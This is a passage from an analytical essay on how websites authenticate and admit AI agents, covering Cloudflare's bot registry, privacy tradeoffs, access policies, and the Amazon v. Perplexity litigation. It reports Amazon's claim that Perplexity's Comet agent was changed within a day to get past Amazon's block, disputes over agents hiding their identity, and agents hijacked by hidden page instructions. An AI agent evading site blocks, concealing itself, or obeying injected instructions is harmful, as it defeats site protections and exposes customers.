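The most prominent list is BotBase, which Cloudflare launched on 1 July 2026. Operators submit their bots and say what they do, how they use content, and whether the operator or its users direct them. Submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare automatically checks them for duplicates and tests each bot's proof of identity (Laxman, *BotBase for Operators*). PPC Land (2026) dates this automated review to 28 August. A signature is only one accepted proof, so a "Verified" label doesn't mean that a bot signs its requests.

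Lee and Elmore define a verified bot as one that identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare can withdraw verified status, which gives operators a reason to behave. Laxman acknowledges that this status increasingly determines how easily sites on Cloudflare's network can admit a bot, although each site makes the final decision.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage if acceptance depends on one company's registry. Cloudflare's other roles strengthen this concern, because an agent's developer could end up depending on the company at nearly every step. Cloudflare sells bot protection to websites, and one of its employees co-wrote the draft standard. In August 2026 it also announced wallets and optional identities for agents, as Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets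 That Pay For What They Access*.

Cloudflare replies that its registry format lets anyone write a list of agents and any site import it, much as sites already share lists of IP addresses. Under its IETF charter, the working group must also avoid creating bottlenecks and consider how its work affects the openness of the web. These protections are useful, but letting anyone write a list doesn't give sites a reason to use it. Meunier and Major recognise the problem in their June version, where they warn that a public list raises the question of who controls entry.

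Personhood credentials would give issuers similar power over people. If many sites required one, a person whose application failed could lose access to all of them. Adler and colleagues list fair access and checks on issuers' power among the problems any system would have to solve.

### The cost to anonymity

Web Bot Auth by itself reveals little about users. In their June version, Meunier and Major require that a signing key not belong to a specific individual, and the IETF's charter excludes checking who the end user is. Sites that want to stop one abusive user or recognise a returning customer are pressing for more to be revealed. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for.

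Akamai's plans show how information collected to stop abuse could also be used for marketing. Akamai wants agents to pass on information about their users so that a site can block one abuser without blocking everyone. It also suggests that site owners could use this information to contact people and bring them back to the site. A customer who sent an agent to compare kettles at ten shops might then hear from all ten, which is a good reason to withhold her identity from shops that don't need it.

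Hashing a user's identity doesn't necessarily hide it. If an operator simply hashes its users' email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Adding a secret to the hash input prevents this. The operator also has to give each site a different label for the same user, or the sites can compare labels and work out which of them she has visited.

Adler and colleagues argue that refusing all new credentials could leave people with less privacy. If fake accounts overwhelm a service, it may start demanding passports, which reveal far more than a personhood credential would. This is plausible, but it assumes services would accept the more private option, and many companies would rather know their customers' names. A person under a repressive government may also be unwilling to approach an official issuer, even if the cryptography protects her afterwards.

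Some tradeoff is probably unavoidable. According to Cloudflare, a system for limiting abuse can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Web Bot Auth gives up the operator's anonymity. Personhood credentials keep the user anonymous and let a service hold her account responsible, but they depend on a limited set of trusted issuers.

Engineers are working on versions that reveal less, such as the anonymous rate limits proposed in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are also developing PACT, a way to verify legitimate traffic without tracking people.

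The kitchen shop can collect less personal information by asking only for the evidence each step requires. A customer's agent could browse kettles without identifying her. To join the forum, she would need to show only that she doesn't already have an account there. The shop would need to know which customer the agent serves only when the agent asks to see her order or exchange her kettle.

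## Deciding which agents to admit, and who answers for them

Once the kitchen shop can recognise some agents, it needs a policy for them. It can block every agent, admit those that identify themselves, admit agents for some actions but not others, or build them a separate interface. Some agent makers argue that a customer's permission should count for more than the shop's policy, and Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over that question since November 2025.

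### Four policies

A shop that bans all agents can turn away only the ones it recognises. Suppose 100 agents visit, 30 identify themselves, and the shop's detector catches 60 percent of the other 70. The shop turns away all 30 declared agents and 42 undeclared ones, and lets in the remaining 28. Operators who want their agents to keep working therefore have a reason to stop declaring them.

Admitting only declared agents gives operators a reason to declare theirs. The shop also knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, although a declared agent can still act for a thief. But the shop loses customers whose agents don't identify themselves, and for now that is most customers who use agents.

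A shop that bases access on the action requested might let any visitor read product pages, but ask the customer to confirm a payment or a new delivery address. The shop doesn't need to detect agents to do this, but someone has to decide how risky each action is, and an order may have to wait until the customer confirms it.

A separate interface, such as an API with limited access tokens, gives the shop the most control. It also takes the most work, and agents that can already use the ordinary pages may ignore it.

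| Policy | Lost custom | Exposure to abuse | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all agents | High | Low from recognised agents, unchanged from hidden ones | Constant work on detection |
| Admit declared agents | High now, lower if more agents sign | Moderate | Checking signatures and keeping a list of operators |
| Admit by action | Low | Low for confirmed actions, moderate for the rest | Sorting actions by risk |
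| Separate interface | Low if agents use it | Low within the interface | Building and maintaining it |

The right choice depends on what an agent could do on the site and what the site loses by refusing it.

| | Bank | Online shop | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost if it refuses an agent | Some goodwill, since few people change banks over this | Often a sale | A post that readers may not have wanted |
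| Worst likely abuse | Someone empties an account | Fraudulent orders, hoarded stock | One operator posing as many members |
| Effort it can afford | High | Low for a small shop | Low, especially with volunteer moderators |
| Sensible policy | A separate interface for reading, with confirmation for payments | Free browsing, with confirmation for risky orders | Free reading, with labels and limits for agents' posts |

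A site can combine policies. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and also restrict them to the public part of the store. An agent that followed both rules could compare products but couldn't log in to a customer's account to buy one.

### Whose permission counts

The case for letting a customer send any agent she likes has four steps:

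1. She is entitled to use her own account.
2. She may choose the software she uses, such as a browser or a password manager.
3. An agent following her instructions does only what she could have done herself.
4. The agent therefore stands in her place, and doesn't need to announce itself.

Sites that want to refuse agents reason differently:

1. The customer may use her account on terms she accepted when she opened it.
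2. She can share her own information, but she can't waive the site's terms on its behalf.
3. An agent involves another company, whose mistakes could affect many customers at once.
4. The site can protect those customers only if it knows which visits involve an agent, so an agent that hides defeats the protection.

The third step of the customer's case is doubtful because an agent can do things she wouldn't or couldn't do herself, such as sending pictures of her account page to a software company with each click, or following instructions hidden in a page where only a program would find them. The fourth step doesn't follow easily, since browsers routinely identify themselves to websites.

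The sites' fourth step is also too strong. The telecom carrier monitored an undeclared agent without knowing its name, and a thief won't declare his agent whatever the rules are. But legitimate agents that go undeclared make attackers harder to find, because a site can't treat undeclared automation as suspicious while most of it is harmless. This harms other customers, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

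Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises the restaurant's menu and sells from it. An agent told to buy one particular kettle is more like a friend sent to collect a customer's dinner, which people normally do without asking the restaurant first. But restaurants can usually refuse to serve the friend too, so the friend comparison doesn't establish a right to be served.

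### How Comet ended up in court

Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that an earlier Perplexity tool, Buy with Pro, placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet instead worked inside customers' own accounts.

Amazon says in its complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it then put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. It says it complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop "covertly" entering the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

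Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how Comet identified itself after Amazon first blocked it, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

Amazon sued within days of the letter. It argued that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying. Amazon presented the case as one about transparency, but its terms would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts even if Perplexity had identified it as an agent, so Perplexity had little to gain from doing so.

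### The March injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon could easily show a loss because its employees had spent many hours building tools to keep Comet out.

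The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks in one place. Power Ventures sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, the appeals court held that users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. Sites now make a very similar argument about agents.

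The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The ban never took effect because the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

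### The August ruling

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning on the federal act went roughly like this:

1. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. That means a person or a company, and Comet's assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.
3. The customer's browser contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers don't.
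4. The customer is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

The California claim failed for the same reason. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed without discussion that the company had accessed Facebook's computers, and it mostly analyzed permission. Here Amazon lost to Perplexity on access, so the judges never decided the main question in the dispute, which was whether a customer's permission is enough when the site objects.

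The judges were also wary because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's site illegally, prosecutors might have been able to charge its customers with helping, even if they had only asked a browser to find a product.

The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, even though Amazon had every reason to produce its best evidence that Comet endangered customers. Its witnesses said that the assistant "may not select the best price", delivery method or product for a customer. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The case was at an early stage, so this doesn't prove that hidden agents are harmless.

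The Ninth Circuit limited the ruling to the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like trespass), and whether an operator with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site. Rijo writes that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". That overstates a preliminary ruling by one regional appeals court about one browser.

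### Amazon turns to its terms of service

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The request failed on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

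The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon. The judges took their clearest description of that connection from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which digital rights groups, Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity. The judges found it consistent with both companies' descriptions of their systems. If Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the third step of the ruling would fail.

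As of December 2026, the August ruling stands and the case is back in the district court. A final judgment is probably a long way off. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and uses them without exposing them to the model. Both statements could be true, because Meta can store a password without giving its model access to it.

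Muse also differs from Comet because it runs in Meta's cloud, as TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) notes, so Meta's machines open the pages. A judge applying the reasoning in the August ruling might decide that Meta, and not only the customer, accesses Amazon's computers. An agent maker that wanted to stay within the ruling would have a reason to move its agent onto customers' devices, where sites find it hardest to detect.

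### What the law and standards settle

The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet or any other agent. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and a site generally doesn't need a court order to block a visitor by technical means.

Terms of service are easiest to enforce against the customer, who accepted them. A site can use them to say which actions agents may take, whether agents must identify themselves and what happens if they break a rule. The terms are less certain to bind the agent's operator, which may never have opened an account. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) wasn't designed to deal with breaches of contract. If courts agree, sites will have to enforce these rules mostly against their own customers, even when they blame the operator.

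Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. Appeals courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow the ruling.

Web Bot Auth, an official standards effort, covers how an agent proves who operates it, but not whether a site must admit it. The six banks plan to ask policymakers to make disclosure mandatory, which suggests that no general rule requires it yet. In Europe, the law that Garmin's customers cited may entitle them to their data, but that isn't the same as a right to send an agent to collect it.

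### Competition

Perplexity says Amazon is using security as an excuse to protect its own business. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the right product. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and TechSpot puts its advertising revenue that year at $68 billion, about a tenth of the company's total.

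Site operators can reply that advertising helps pay for the shop, and that a company with a commercial motive may also have a security concern. Customers' accounts contain addresses, orders and saved payment cards, so keeping agents out of them isn't obviously a pretext.

A site that says it blocks rivals' agents for security would be hard to believe if it gave its own agent full access but refused a rival's agent that identified itself, accepted limited permissions and asked the customer to confirm each purchase. The size of the site matters too. A customer whose agent can't use the kitchen shop can buy her kettle elsewhere, but a refusal by Amazon closes off a large part of online shopping to her agent.

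### Accessibility and research

Someone who is blind or has a tremor may find it much easier to tell an agent what to buy than to work through a checkout page. Banning agents might slow other customers by a few minutes, but it could leave this person unable to shop without help. The site should make its own pages accessible, but until it does, this person may still need an agent.

An exemption for disabled customers would require them to disclose a disability. Letting all customers use agents for the same limited set of actions avoids this. It also protects people who use other assistive software, which detectors can mistake for a bot.

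Civil liberties groups worry about journalists and researchers, some of whom rely on automated tools. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage their work in the public interest. This is a strong argument against making the use of such tools a crime, but a much weaker one against a site blocking an agent or closing an account, because the researcher then loses access but doesn't risk prosecution.

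### One operator, 10,000 users and 50 abusers

Some of the agents a shop admits will break its rules. Suppose 10,000 people use the same cloud agent at the kitchen shop, and 50 of them use it to hoard stock and abuse refunds. Each abuser costs the shop $200 a month. Each honest user brings in $3 of profit, but 60 percent of honest users would buy the same things themselves if the shop blocked the agent. Blocking it would therefore cost the shop an average of $1.20 per honest user.

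The shop might instead try to detect the abusers and suspend everyone it flags. Suppose its detector catches 90 percent of abusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users.

| Response | Abusers stopped | Honest users affected | Monthly cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Block the operator | 50 | 9,950 | $11,940 |
| Suspend flagged users | 45 | About 100 | About $1,300 |

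Blocking the operator costs slightly more than tolerating the abuse. With 60 abusers instead of 50, blocking would cost slightly less. A shop that couldn't tell the users apart would then have a financial reason to turn away 9,940 honest people to stop 60 abusers. A separate label for each user, like Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, would remove that reason.

Suspending individual users is far cheaper, but it removes about twice as many honest people as abusers. Having a person review all 145 cases first, at ten minutes each, would take about 24 hours and probably cost more than the $300 a month the shop earns from the honest users it flagged. A shop that considered only profit might skip the review, so fair treatment probably requires a rule, set by the shop itself or by a regulator.

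### Whether to suspend the user, the agent or the operator

The right target depends on who could have prevented the problem.

If a customer told her agent to hoard kettles, the shop should suspend her account and report her to the agent's operator. Otherwise, she may open another account and send the same agent back. If she asked for one kettle and the agent ordered three, the shop only needs to cancel two. If a web page hijacked the agent, the shop should cancel the agent's access token but leave the customer's account open, since she is one of the victims.

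Suspending the agent ends the session but doesn't punish anyone. The customer can start a new session with the same software, which will make the same mistakes. When many customers' agents break the same rule in the same way, the fault is probably in the software, and the shop needs to deal with the operator. The shop could lower the operator's rate limit or stop accepting its orders until the operator fixes the problem, while still letting its agents read product pages.

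Buy with Pro would have been a simpler case, at least as Amazon describes it. Perplexity managed the accounts that placed the orders, so suspending them would have penalised Perplexity directly. With Comet, the accounts belong to Amazon's own customers.

Perplexity argued in court that any intent in its assistant's actions belongs to the user, because the software has none of its own. If so, the user may also have to take the blame when the assistant breaks a rule she has never read. That seems fair if she asked for the forbidden action, but if the software misunderstood her, the responsibility seems to lie with its developer.

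The shop often won't know whether a dishonest instruction, a software error or a hijacking caused an order, because all three can lead to the same order. The shop can hold the order, tell the customer what her agent did and ask whether she wanted it, before deciding whether to close her account.
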